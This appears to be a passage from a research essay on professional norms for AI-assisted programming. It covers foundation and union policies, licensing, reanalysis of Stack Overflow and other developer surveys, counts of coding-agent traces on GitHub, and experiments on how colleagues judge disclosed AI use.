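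The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published non-binding advice in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026). The guide recommends that projects state their position on AI-generated content. It also recommends that people who report security flaws disclose how they used AI, demonstrate the flaw privately and propose a fix where possible. It accepts that maintainers may be unable to recognize AI-written work, so it asks reporters for evidence a maintainer can test.

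The Software Freedom Conservancy, a long-standing critic of Copilot, told developers in 2022 to give up GitHub. In June 2026, however, it published advice on how to contribute with generative AI tools, *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC*. It presented the recommendations as best practices, not requirements.

### Unions and other groups of workers

Worker groups have bargained mostly over AI's effect on jobs and working conditions, and less over the quality or ownership of code. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed to notify the union ZeniMax Workers United when AI might affect its members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. Such an agreement binds the employer, unlike a code of ethics. The union's roughly 300 members at the video game company ZeniMax were mostly testers rather than programmers, but coding agents now do testing too.

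In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter organized by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which is not a union. Among other things, they wanted non-managers to have a say in whether and how their teams used AI. Amazon had no obligation to agree. The demand would give that choice to a group of colleagues, but an engineer who objects to mandates might want to decide for herself.

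Under German law, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected to represent the company's staff, to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let one council block ChatGPT, because staff used private accounts and the employer could not see what they did. Usage dashboards like Amazon's and Meta's would probably need the council's consent.

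### A profession without a licence

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) applied its code of ethics to AI-generated work. Under the code, engineers may approve, sign or seal only work that they prepared or reviewed, or that others did under their responsible charge. This is close to the kernel's rule on sign-offs, but licensing adds a legal penalty. American states license engineers, and the law requires a licensed engineer's seal for many structures. An engineer who seals drawings she hasn't checked can lose her licence and with it the right to do that work.

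Attempts to license programmers in the United States have mostly failed. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. ACM opposed licensing in 1999 as premature and unlikely to improve software, but the IEEE Computer Society later helped develop a national exam. Only 81 people took the exam between 2013 and 2019, when the organizers dropped it. Most programmers can work without a licence, a degree or membership of a professional society.

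ACM enforces its code of ethics. On James Madison University's page *ACM Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*, an officer of the committee describes serving on panels that investigate complaints. But the worst penalty ACM can impose is expulsion, which doesn't stop a programmer from working. A foundation can impose a more useful penalty by refusing a programmer's code.

#### Who cites whom

Some software projects cite the foundations' statements in their own rules on AI, which suggests that those statements carry weight. Trusted Firmware, which develops security software for processors, bases its AI policy on the Linux Foundation's and Apache's. In *Generative AI*, the developers of RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices, reproduce the Linux Foundation's statement but point out that RTEMS is not a Linux Foundation project. The developers of a data-sharing project at Eclipse follow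 the foundation's handbook except where their own rules differ, according to *Using AI tools when contributing*.

Citations of the professional codes are harder to find. The software company Shift iQ lists the joint ACM and IEEE code under *Values* in its contributor documentation, as a general statement, not a rule on AI. The AI rules of Apache, the Linux Foundation, OpenInfra and OpenJS refer to some combination of copyright law, licences, the Developer Certificate of Origin and one another, but not to ACM or IEEE. Shopify's memo and Coinbase's order, as reported, did not refer to a professional code either. These examples are not a systematic count, and a code may have influenced people who wrote rules without citing it. Still, the examples suggest that programmers look to the organizations that can accept or refuse their work for rules on AI.

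Even the foundations have limited influence over their projects. Apache's draft recommendations are open for projects to "adopt, adapt, or ignore". The Academy Software Foundation, which hosts software for film production, explains in *AI-Assisted Development at the ASWF* that projects may contradict its guide. Contributors have less freedom over licensing, where Apache relies on an agreement they have signed.

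#### Courts, contracts and teaching

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM code changes programmers' decisions. They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. The instruction made no measurable difference to their answers. This is good evidence that reminding people of a code has little immediate effect on their decisions. The experiment could not detect slower effects, such as those of years of teaching, or a code's use in a lawsuit.

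American courts have been reluctant to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court declined to recognize "computer malpractice" as a new kind of claim, holding that technical complexity alone did not justify greater liability. A programmer's customer therefore usually has to sue under the contract or for ordinary negligence.

A written standard can count against a firm that has adopted it. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard of care in helping a client buy a computer system. The firm's own guidelines incorporated the accounting profession's standards for such advice. A software company that tells clients it follows the ACM code, or that a person reviews all its AI-written code, could face a similar argument if a patch that nobody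 had read caused damage. That risk may be one reason so few employers cite these codes.

Contracts offer another route, because many software contracts require the supplier to work in a "professional" manner or follow good industry practice without defining either. If the two sides later disagree about whether anyone should have read an agent's code, their lawyers need evidence of what competent programmers do. The foundations' policies would probably be more persuasive than the older codes, because they cover AI directly and all make a human accountable for the result. They are less useful on whether the supplier should have disclosed AI use, since their disclosure rules differ.

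University students are the most dependable audience for the professional codes. To gain accreditation from ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, a department must show that its graduates can recognize their professional responsibilities and make informed ethical judgements. Lecturers often use the ACM code to teach this. A student who learns that she should approve only work she has good reason to trust may bring that expectation to her first code review, even if she never reads the ACM code again. In Bicchieri's terms, teaching a whole class the same rule also gives each student some reason to believe that her future colleagues accept it. After graduating, she will learn mostly from her team whether they follow it.

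## Surveys and repository counts: what developers use, trust and approve of

Unlike codes and policies, Stack Overflow's annual developer survey records what programmers themselves do and think. It added AI in 2023, which makes it one of the longest such records. Developers do use AI more each year. Most of the reported fall in approval and trust probably comes from a change in whom Stack Overflow asked, though people usually take it to mean that developers like and trust AI less.

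### Four years of Stack Overflow surveys

| Year | Responses | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | about 89,000 | 44% | 77% of people who used AI or planned to | 42% of users |
| 2024 | about 65,000 | 62% | 72% of people who used AI or planned to | 43% of users |
| 2025 | about 49,000 | 79% | 60% of everyone | 33% of everyone |
| 2026 | 30,903 | 83% (reworded question) | 62% of everyone | no comparable figure |

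Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for use up to 2025. The 2026 figure comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an account of the results by the training company Ardan Labs. Many respondents skip questions. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use, and in 2026, 14,428 people, fewer than half of all respondents, said how they felt about AI tools.

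Anyone can take part in Stack Overflow's developer survey. The company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. This may matter more each year, because many programmers now ask an AI tool what they would once have looked up on the site. Responses have fallen by about two thirds since 2023, and if the keenest AI users stopped visiting first, the remaining respondents would be more sceptical of AI than programmers in general.

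The 2026 survey may also have reached a different mix of people than the 2025 survey. The share who said they worked in an organization of one person rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow suggests that agents have made it easier to work alone, but it also reports that the share who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same.

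Stack Overflow has changed its question about use twice. Through 2024, it asked whether people used AI tools in their development process. In 2025 it split the "yes" answer by frequency, and 13.7% chose "monthly or infrequently". Some of them might have answered no to the older question. Even if all of them had, use would still have risen by about 20 percentage points from 2023 to 2025, but by only three from 2024 to 2025. In 2026 Stack Overflow asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds they used. A list can remind people of tools they would otherwise forget to count, while "at work" leaves out hobby projects. The rise from 79% in 2025 to 83% in 2026 is therefore too small to interpret.

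Stack Overflow's headline figure for 2025 was 84%, which included people who only planned to use AI. Comparing it with the 83% for 2026 would wrongly suggest that use had stopped growing.

### Why approval probably fell less than it seems

Favourable answers in Stack Overflow's survey fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, and unfavourable ones rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Stack Overflow explains this as novelty giving way to "pragmatic evaluation". But in 2024 it asked only people who used AI tools or planned to, about 46,000 of the 61,000 who answered the question on use. In 2025 it asked everybody, including the 16% who didn't use AI and had no plans to.

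If nobody who used AI or planned to had changed their mind since 2024, and everyone else disliked it, 72% of the 84% who used it or planned to would have answered favourably. That is about 60% of all answers, which is what Stack Overflow found. Unfavourable answers would have come to about 22%, compared with the actual 20%.

The trust figures follow the same pattern. In 2024 only current users answered, and 43% of them trusted the output while 31% distrusted it. If those users had not changed their minds and all the non-users included in 2025 distrusted AI, trust would have been about 34% that year and distrust about 46%. The actual figures were 33% and 46%. Stack Overflow also says it introduced a neutral answer in 2025, but about a quarter of users in 2024 already neither trusted nor distrusted the output.

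The match is suspiciously good, because some non-users surely have no strong view of AI. If so, opinion among users must have worsened somewhat. They had reasons to be less favorable: in the 2025 survey, 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. But a modest decline among users is much smaller than the change the published series suggests.

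All four years can be roughly compared by the share of all respondents who viewed AI favourably. In 2023 about 70% of respondents used AI or planned to, and 77% of those viewed it favourably, which makes 54% of all respondents. The same calculation gives 55% for 2024. Stack Overflow then found 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Approval among all respondents may well have been rising throughout, although the 2023 and 2024 figures are minimums because they leave out anyone who viewed AI favourably but neither used it nor planned to.

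Approval among users can fall while use rises, even if nobody becomes disillusioned, because the first people to adopt a tool are usually those who like it most. From 2023 to 2024, the share of respondents who used AI or planned to rose by about six percentage points, but the share who were in that group and had a favourable view rose by only about one. Most of the newcomers were apparently unenthusiastic, which lowered the group's approval rate. Approval falls faster when employers make reluctant staff use AI.

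Approval changed little from 2025 to 2026, but opinions seem to have become stronger. "Very favourable" answers rose from 23% to 32%. Part of the rise may be due to wording, because Stack Overflow changed the next option from "favourable" to "somewhat favourable", and people who simply liked AI tools may have found that too weak and chosen "very favourable" instead. Among daily users, 71% had at least a somewhat favourable view.

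### Three figures for trust in 2025

Stack Overflow has published three different figures for trust in AI output in 2025. Its results page (Stack Overflow, 2025) gives 33%, the sum of the 3.1% who "highly" trusted the output and the 29.6% who "somewhat" trusted it. This is the figure to use because it covers all respondents and both positive answers.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI output fell from 40% in previous years to 29%. The 29% probably counts only the "somewhat trust" answer, with the decimal dropped instead of rounded. The earlier 40% fits that explanation, since about 40% of users "somewhat" trusted the output in 2024.

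The 31% is harder to trace. The results page of Stack Overflow (2026) gives it as the previous year's level of trust, without explanation. It matches the 2025 figure for developers with more than ten years' experience, of whom 2.5% highly trusted the output and 28.6% somewhat trusted it. It could also be a mistake, because 31% was both the share who distrusted AI in 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025) and the share who used agents in 2025.

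### How trust appeared to rise from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow used the 31% to announce that trust had made "a huge increase" to more than 87% in 2026. The starting figure is only slightly wrong, but the question had changed completely. In 2025 respondents rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose the statement that best described when they trusted it:

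| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 people |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it". A programmer who checks every line an agent writes because it is often slightly wrong might have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she would tick the first answer in the table, and Stack Overflow would count her among the people who trust AI, although her opinion is the same.

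The same table doesn't show a fall in trust either. It reports that 23% of respondents trust AI for many tasks, with or without important decisions, but this doesn't measure the same thing as the 2025 figure of 33%.

On their own, the 2026 answers are more useful for understanding norms than the old scale. The largest group, 48%, trusts output it can check, and most written policies in open-source projects ask contributors to check it. Stack Overflow's summary is slightly imprecise in saying that this group trusts AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", because risky jobs may be exactly the ones these people are willing to delegate if they have good tests.

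### Agents, and a poll of 1,100 people

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work, and 14% used them daily. When Stack Overflow polled 1,100 people in late April 2026, 59% used agents and 37% used them daily, though most users rarely or never let them run entirely on their own (*Agents on a leash*).

With 1,100 respondents, the 59% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 28-point rise. But the poll and the annual survey may have attracted different people. The annual survey covers pay, programming languages and job satisfaction as well as AI, whereas this poll was about agents, so people with no interest in agents had less reason to answer it. The poll also included professionals outside programming. Half of the senior executives used agents every day, compared with 40% of the full-stack developers.

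The meaning of "agent" was shifting too. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey defined agents as software that operates "with minimal to no direct human intervention". A programmer who approved each of Claude Code's steps might therefore have said they didn't use agents, though a year later nearly everyone would have called the same tool an agent.

Even so, most of the increase appears to be real. In the 2026 annual survey, which had a much larger sample than the poll, 66% of AI users used coding agents. If 83% of respondents used AI, about 55% of all respondents used agents, which is close to the poll's result.

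A labelling mistake, rather than a backlash, probably explains why the poll also appears to show a rise in people who use no AI at all, from 14% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. In the 2025 survey, 13.8% said they used AI only for autocomplete, and 37.9% said they did not use agents and did not plan to. Stack Overflow seems to have swapped these figures in the chart comparing the two years, putting roughly 14% beside the answer for people who use no AI at all and 37% beside the one for people who use AI but not agents.

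A separate question in the 2025 survey offers a better comparison because it asked about AI tools of any kind. 21.5% of respondents said they did not use them, almost exactly the share in the 2026 poll. SlashData (2026), a research firm that surveys developers, found that the share of professionals who did not use them fell from 24% to 12% between early 2025 and early 2026. The share of programmers who avoid AI was therefore either steady or falling.

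### What other surveys found

Google's DORA programme, which studies how organizations build and run software, found a similar combination of wide use and limited trust. In 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work (Google Cloud, 2025), up from 76% the year before (TechTarget, 2025), and 65% relied on it at least moderately for software development (Google, *How are developers using AI?*, 2025).

DORA's respondents could choose among five levels of trust in AI. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* reports that 4% trusted it a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all, which leaves about 46% in the middle. One could report that 24% of respondents trust AI, or 70% if the middle group is included. Google sells AI tools, but it has published the results for both ends of the scale.

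JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI ones, found much higher use of agents than Stack Overflow did. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used agents at least weekly. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers by employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. Weighting corrects for having too many JetBrains customers, but it can't correct for people being more likely to answer because they are interested in AI. JetBrains restricts its figures to people who write code in a technical job, and it surveys in eight languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some of the gap between its 90% and Stack Overflow's 55% therefore comes from differences in who each survey counts.

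JetBrains also asked respondents how much of their code from the previous month was written entirely by agents. The average was about 47%, with 38% written with some AI assistance and 27% without any. These add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as "21%–40%" and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled down to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Respondents were also relying on memory, since few developers keep count.

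Developers varied widely around the average. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that about 22% had agents write more than four fifths of their code, while 23% wrote about three quarters of theirs by hand. The share who relied almost entirely on agents was about twice as high in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe. Programmers who mainly use C and C++ wrote the most by hand, averaging 38% of their code. Open-source bans on AI have also clustered in low-level system software, much of it written in those two languages. The same features of the work may explain both facts, but contributors to these projects also have less reason to think that everyone else has moved to agents.

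The link between experience and developers' response to AI seems to have changed between 2025 and 2026, although the evidence comes from different surveys. In Stack Overflow's 2025 results, the most experienced developers were the most likely to distrust AI strongly. In JetBrains' 2026 results, senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write most of their code. Senior developers may have changed their minds as the tools improved, or they may still distrust AI but be better able to check its output.

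*State of Devs 2026*, an annual survey run by the group Devographics, gives the clearest evidence that wide use of AI can go with deep disagreement about it. AI use was extremely common among the 5,463 people who answered between July and September, but by the published counts, 50% had a positive opinion of AI, 39% negative and 11% neutral. (The introduction puts the negative share at 42%, which does not match the counts.) The question was about AI in general, so a programmer could object to data centres or layoffs and still like her coding agent. That probably explains much of the difference from Stack Overflow's survey, which asked about AI tools at work and found 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable.

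Surveys devoted to AI attract enthusiasts, which is the opposite of the problem with a general survey. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes the organizers' own warning about this in another 2026 survey, of 7,258 web developers.

### Agent traces on GitHub

Unlike surveys, repository records don't depend on who chooses to respond. Coding agents often leave traces in a project: an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, a co-author line in a commit, or a pull request from the agent's own account. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces. Three of the researchers also collected the 281 AI policies.

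*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives a mid-October 2025 estimate that between 15% and 19% of these projects had adopted coding agents. The researchers' estimate was 22% to 29% in February 2026, and 26% to 33% when they repeated the search in early April.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created since the end of August 2025 had adopted coding agents. The lower figure counts every new project with a visible trace of an agent. Of those projects, 7,680 had agent files or had told the version control system to ignore such files, which also reveals agent use. Another 1,510 had traces only in their commits or pull requests.

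The higher figure allows for projects that hid their traces. Among the 7,680 projects with file traces, 73% also had commit traces. If commit traces also identify 73% of the adopters without file traces, the 1,510 found this way imply a total of about 2,060 such adopters, which raises the overall figure to 76%. This estimate assumes that people who leave no agent files are as likely as others to leave a co-author line. That assumption is weak because somebody who hides one trace probably hides the other. Developers can also switch off all of these traces, so even 76% may be too low.

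Other features of the method push the figures up. One commit by one contributor makes a project an adopter, and commit traces stay in the history after the contributor stops using the tool, so the estimate can hardly fall. The sample also included only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars. A new project built by an agent can reach the first two thresholds in days, while one written by hand may take months, and many handwritten projects would still have been too small to count in April.

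The new projects are also unusual in that many are tools for AI agents, whose developers would be expected to use agents. They tend to have fewer contributors than older projects, so their developers have fewer colleagues whose expectations could restrain them.

The older projects are therefore better evidence of whether groups with established habits adopt agents. Among these projects, about 31% of the tenth with the most pull requests had visible agent files, against 8% of the tenth with the fewest. Busy projects have more people who might add such a file, but they also have the most code review, which evidently did not prevent adoption.

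Among projects with visible agent files, the new ones also tended to have a larger share of AI-assisted commits. These made up more than a fifth of the total in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones. Nearly a quarter of the new ones had agent files but no commits with a trace of AI, either because nobody used the agent or because its work was committed under a person's name.

These percentages count projects, so they can't be compared with the share of programmers who use agents. They suggest that the use of agents has spread faster than written rules about AI. About a quarter to a third of older projects had traces of agents in April 2026, while only 12% of the 2,000 most popular repositories had an AI policy that researchers could find. The samples differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

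### Answers given under pressure

A programmer can use a tool every day without approving of it. Some of the Coinbase engineers who set up an AI tool in the week before the deadline presumably did so to keep their jobs, and all of them could truthfully say in a survey that they used AI. High use in 2026 is therefore strong evidence of what programmers do, but only weak evidence of what they would choose if their employers left the decision to them.

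Employers' restrictions could also lower the usage figures. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's IT or security team had strict rules against using AI agents, and 41% disagreed. Some of the later rise in use may have come from employers lifting restrictions rather than developers changing their opinions.

Pressure to use AI distorts some survey answers more than others. An employee who runs pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard may truthfully report using an agent for hours a day. Opinions are safer to give, at least when an outside organization runs the survey and publishes no names. When the survey is run by an employer that counts AI use in performance reviews, a favourable answer may only show that the respondent knows which answer the employer wants. Pressure can distort reports of benefits in the same way, and these reports can also change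 quickly. The share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

Fear of losing their jobs adds to the pressure on developers to learn tools they dislike. More than a quarter of *State of Devs* respondents thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control.

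Researchers could separate employer pressure from developers' own preference by comparing employees with freelancers. If freelancers use agents as much as employees do, mandates can't explain much of the rise in agent use. This comparison should soon be possible, because Stack Overflow's survey records both employment status and AI use, and the company plans to release individual responses from 2026. Researchers would need to account for freelancers choosing different work and facing pressure from clients.

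DORA's *Survey Questions* partly measures the pressure to use AI by asking to what extent people feel that using it at work is mandatory, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". This comes closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than any question about use or trust, because it is about what others require. But it would not distinguish a manager's order from a sense that teammates would disapprove of a refusal. A survey could ask about managers and teammates separately, then ask the teammates whether they would disapprove.

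## Experiments on how colleagues judge disclosed AI use

Programmers may say in a survey that they approve of AI and still think less of a colleague who admits using it. To test this, researchers have asked engineers to rate the person who wrote a piece of code. They tell a randomly chosen group that the person used AI and tell the rest that the person did not. Everyone sees the same code, so if the first group gives lower ratings, the likely reason is what they were told about AI use. This is harder to isolate in real pull requests, because AI-written changes also differ from human ones in other ways, such as size. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21.

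A lower rating is direct evidence of a norm because it is a kind of punishment. Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires some people to believe that others may punish them for breaking the rule, and an experiment can show whether they are right. The evidence is weaker if a reviewer only assumes that an author who used AI could not have written the code alone, since that is a judgement about ability rather than disapproval. In either case, the author loses some respect and has a reason not to disclose her AI use.

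### Competence ratings at a Chinese technology company

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied a large Chinese technology company that had installed its own AI coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on every engineer's computer. After a year of promotion, only 41% of the company's 28,698 engineers had tried it, as Çıtak (2025) reports in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. The researchers suspected that engineers worried about looking incompetent.

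Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to review the same Python code, supposedly written by a male or female colleague who had or had not used AI. On an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the colleague's competence at an average of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. In their 2025 summary of the experiment in *Research*, the researchers describe this as a drop of 9%.

Researchers often express such a gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Here the standard deviation was about two points, so a drop of 0.62 points gives d = -0.31. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen author who used AI would be rated higher than one who did not about 41% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

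The reviewers did not think the code was worse. Its quality ratings averaged 7.02 and 6.90 in the two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also marked women down more than men for using AI, by 0.83 points compared with 0.41.

The penalty for AI use came from reviewers who had not adopted the assistant themselves. The effect size (d) was -0.46 among these reviewers and -0.02 among adopters, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later experiment at Microsoft. Male non-adopters penalized women especially heavily, rating those who used AI 1.79 points lower than those who did not.

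In a separate survey, Gai and colleagues asked 919 engineers whether their managers would rate their coding ability lower for using AI. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Fear of a penalty may have kept some engineers from using the tool, or those who had already decided against it may have been more likely to say that managers would penalize its use. Either way, fear explains only part of the low adoption, because the average expected penalty was below 2 on a 7-point scale and 39% of the engineers who expected almost no penalty had still not adopted the assistant.

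### Penalties outside programming

People outside programming face the penalty too. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In each experiment, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if he used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading, did not help.

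Participants who often used AI also had less trust in people who disclosed using it, unlike the adopters in Gai's experiment. The penalty was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology. Butler and colleagues take these results to mean that the penalty will last as AI spreads. Schilke and Reimann were more cautious, writing in May 2025 that it was unclear whether the penalty would fade.

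Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, explains that people lose trust because disclosed AI use breaks "taken-for-granted human-centered norms". When someone discloses AI use, others see the work as less typical of how the job is done, the person as less committed to it, and the result as less authentically theirs. If this is right, some of the lost trust should return as working with AI becomes typical. But colleagues might still doubt the commitment of someone who leaves the work to a machine, even if everyone does it.

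Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI use persists even where most people use AI. In its survey, 94% of office workers used AI at work. In a companion experiment in spring 2026, 961 American office workers judged a colleague by an email summarizing a business proposal. When a note said the colleague had used AI, the workers rated the colleague as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project.

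The laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants who said their workplaces celebrated AI use. This fits Cialdini and colleagues' distinction between what people do and what they approve of. The finding is weaker evidence than the main result because Atlassian could not randomly assign people to workplaces. People who like AI may both join such companies and judge AI users more kindly.

### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

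AI coding tools were widely used and officially approved at Microsoft when Butler and colleagues ran their experiment there in October and November 2025. Of the 447 engineers who took part, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Two of the four commit messages ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation" and the other two with "No AI was used in generating the code". Two of the commit authors were junior engineers and two were senior, and the researchers randomly assigned a piece of code and a statement to each.

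The researchers combined four ratings of each author's ability into a competence score, measured roughly in standard deviations. Authors who used AI scored 0.034 lower (95% confidence interval -0.130 to 0.061), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this scale, Gai's penalty would be about twice the largest penalty in the interval. The experiment therefore suggests that a penalty of that size is very unlikely at Microsoft, but one nearly half as large is still possible.

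The same reviewers did penalize junior authors. They scored an author labelled "Principal Engineer" 0.178 higher on competence than one labelled "Level 1 Engineer", and rated the senior author's code as better, more readable and more secure. The researchers roughly estimate that such bias could account for a third of the extra pushback junior engineers receive in code reviews at Google. The result also shows that the experiment could detect a modest bias from a label.

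The AI label was less prominent than the author's title, however. The title appeared in a header with the name and photograph, whereas the AI statement was one sentence in the commit message, and the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed it. Some evidently had, because 28 of 238 written comments on the AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But if only half the reviewers noticed the sentence, the effect on those who did would be about twice the average, and the interval for them would extend to about -0.26, nearly as large as Gai's penalty.

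The statement also presented AI as an assistant to a human author. Butler and colleagues cite an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which engineers were more likely to reject patches labelled as machine-written than patches labelled as human-written. The machine in that study worked alone, and the experiment predates language models. The Microsoft result is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would judge a patch that an agent wrote from start to finish.

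### Whether normal use explains the difference

Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty did not appear at Microsoft because nearly everyone there uses AI. Gai's figures allow a rough check. If adopters everywhere judged like the adopters in China, and non-adopters like the non-adopters there, the average penalty would depend only on the share of each group:

- **Chinese company, 41% adopters:** 0.59 × (-0.46) + 0.41 × (-0.02) ≈ -0.28
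- **Microsoft, 97.8% adopters:** 0.022 × (-0.46) + 0.978 × (-0.02) ≈ -0.03

The first result is close to the -0.31 that Gai and colleagues found, and the second is close to the -0.034 at Microsoft. The second match is partly luck, since the Microsoft estimate has a wide interval and uses a competence score that is not in quite the same units as d. Normal use could still account for the whole difference between the two companies.

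Other explanations remain possible. The adopters in China chose to use AI, many of them probably because they already liked it. An engineer who adopts AI only because his employer insists might still mark down colleagues who use it. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this. If 59% of its engineers had kept the non-adopters' attitude after they started using AI, the penalty would have been about as large as Gai's. But this assumes that the two workforces started with similar views and that the Microsoft reviewers noticed the label.

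The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to how common AI use was. The author being judged was identifiably male or female in Gai's experiment but had a gender-neutral name in Microsoft's. Microsoft's engineers each saw both AI statements, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and evened out their ratings, especially as their employer was running the study and wanted them to use AI. Researchers could better test whether ratings depend on how common AI use is by repeating Gai's experiment at the same company, where more engineers presumably use AI now.

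### How open-source developers credit AI

Open-source projects provide less controlled evidence than experiments of how people credit AI. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) analysed 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025 that mentioned AI tools. In 29.5% of them, developers explicitly credited AI, for example with "generated by Copilot". In another 1.0%, they acknowledged its help more loosely, and in 64.8%, they mentioned a tool without saying that it had done any of the work.

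The 29.5% doesn't measure how often developers disclose AI-assisted commits, because the search was designed to find mentions of AI and would miss most developers who used it without saying so. It also found many commits about AI tools, such as "Adding Copilot support", which someone may have written by hand. Horikawa and colleagues provide a better starting point because they counted all commits in the repositories they studied. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of those commits carried an agent's signature. This is a minimum for agent use because many agent commits are unsigned.

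Developers credited Claude explicitly in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned it, but Copilot in only 9.0%. Default settings are a simpler explanation for this gap than different cultures among the tools' users, to which Kraishan attributes it. Claude Code adds a co-author line unless the user changes the setting. Horikawa and colleagues report that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

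Defaults may also explain much of the rise in explicit credit, from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025. The figure jumped from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September. A jump that large in two months looks more like a change in the software or in what the search returned than a change in norms. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, so the sample may not be representative.

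Kraishan found no sign of a backlash against developers who credited AI. Their pull requests drew an average of 3.7 comments, compared with 3.1 for those that only mentioned a tool, and 38% of the comments contained questions, compared with 31%. The tone was close to neutral in both groups. Kraishan concluded that reviewers were curious rather than hostile.

Kraishan's study is weak evidence about how much disclosing AI use hurts developers, because it did not compare those who disclosed it with those who hid it. Kraishan measured tone by counting positive and negative words, so a polite bug report could count as negative and a sarcastic remark as neutral. According to the study's table, 93% of the commits came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, where there may be few people to object. Open hostility seems to have been rare in these projects, but a reviewer can lose respect for an author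 without writing anything rude.

### Hiding AI use

Some people avoid these judgements by hiding their AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports from interviews with computing students that most hid it from classmates and instructors, for instance by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight of the 19 said they were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. This resembles the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition, since what these students did depended on what they saw others do. Many felt guilty about hiding their AI use but still did not disclose it. Students may have more to fear than professionals, however, because using AI can count as cheating.

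People in ordinary jobs hide their AI use too. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers describe removing signs of AI from their work. One didn't tell older colleagues she used it because she thought they looked down on AI. This protected her reputation, but concealment also keeps colleagues from learning how others use the tools.

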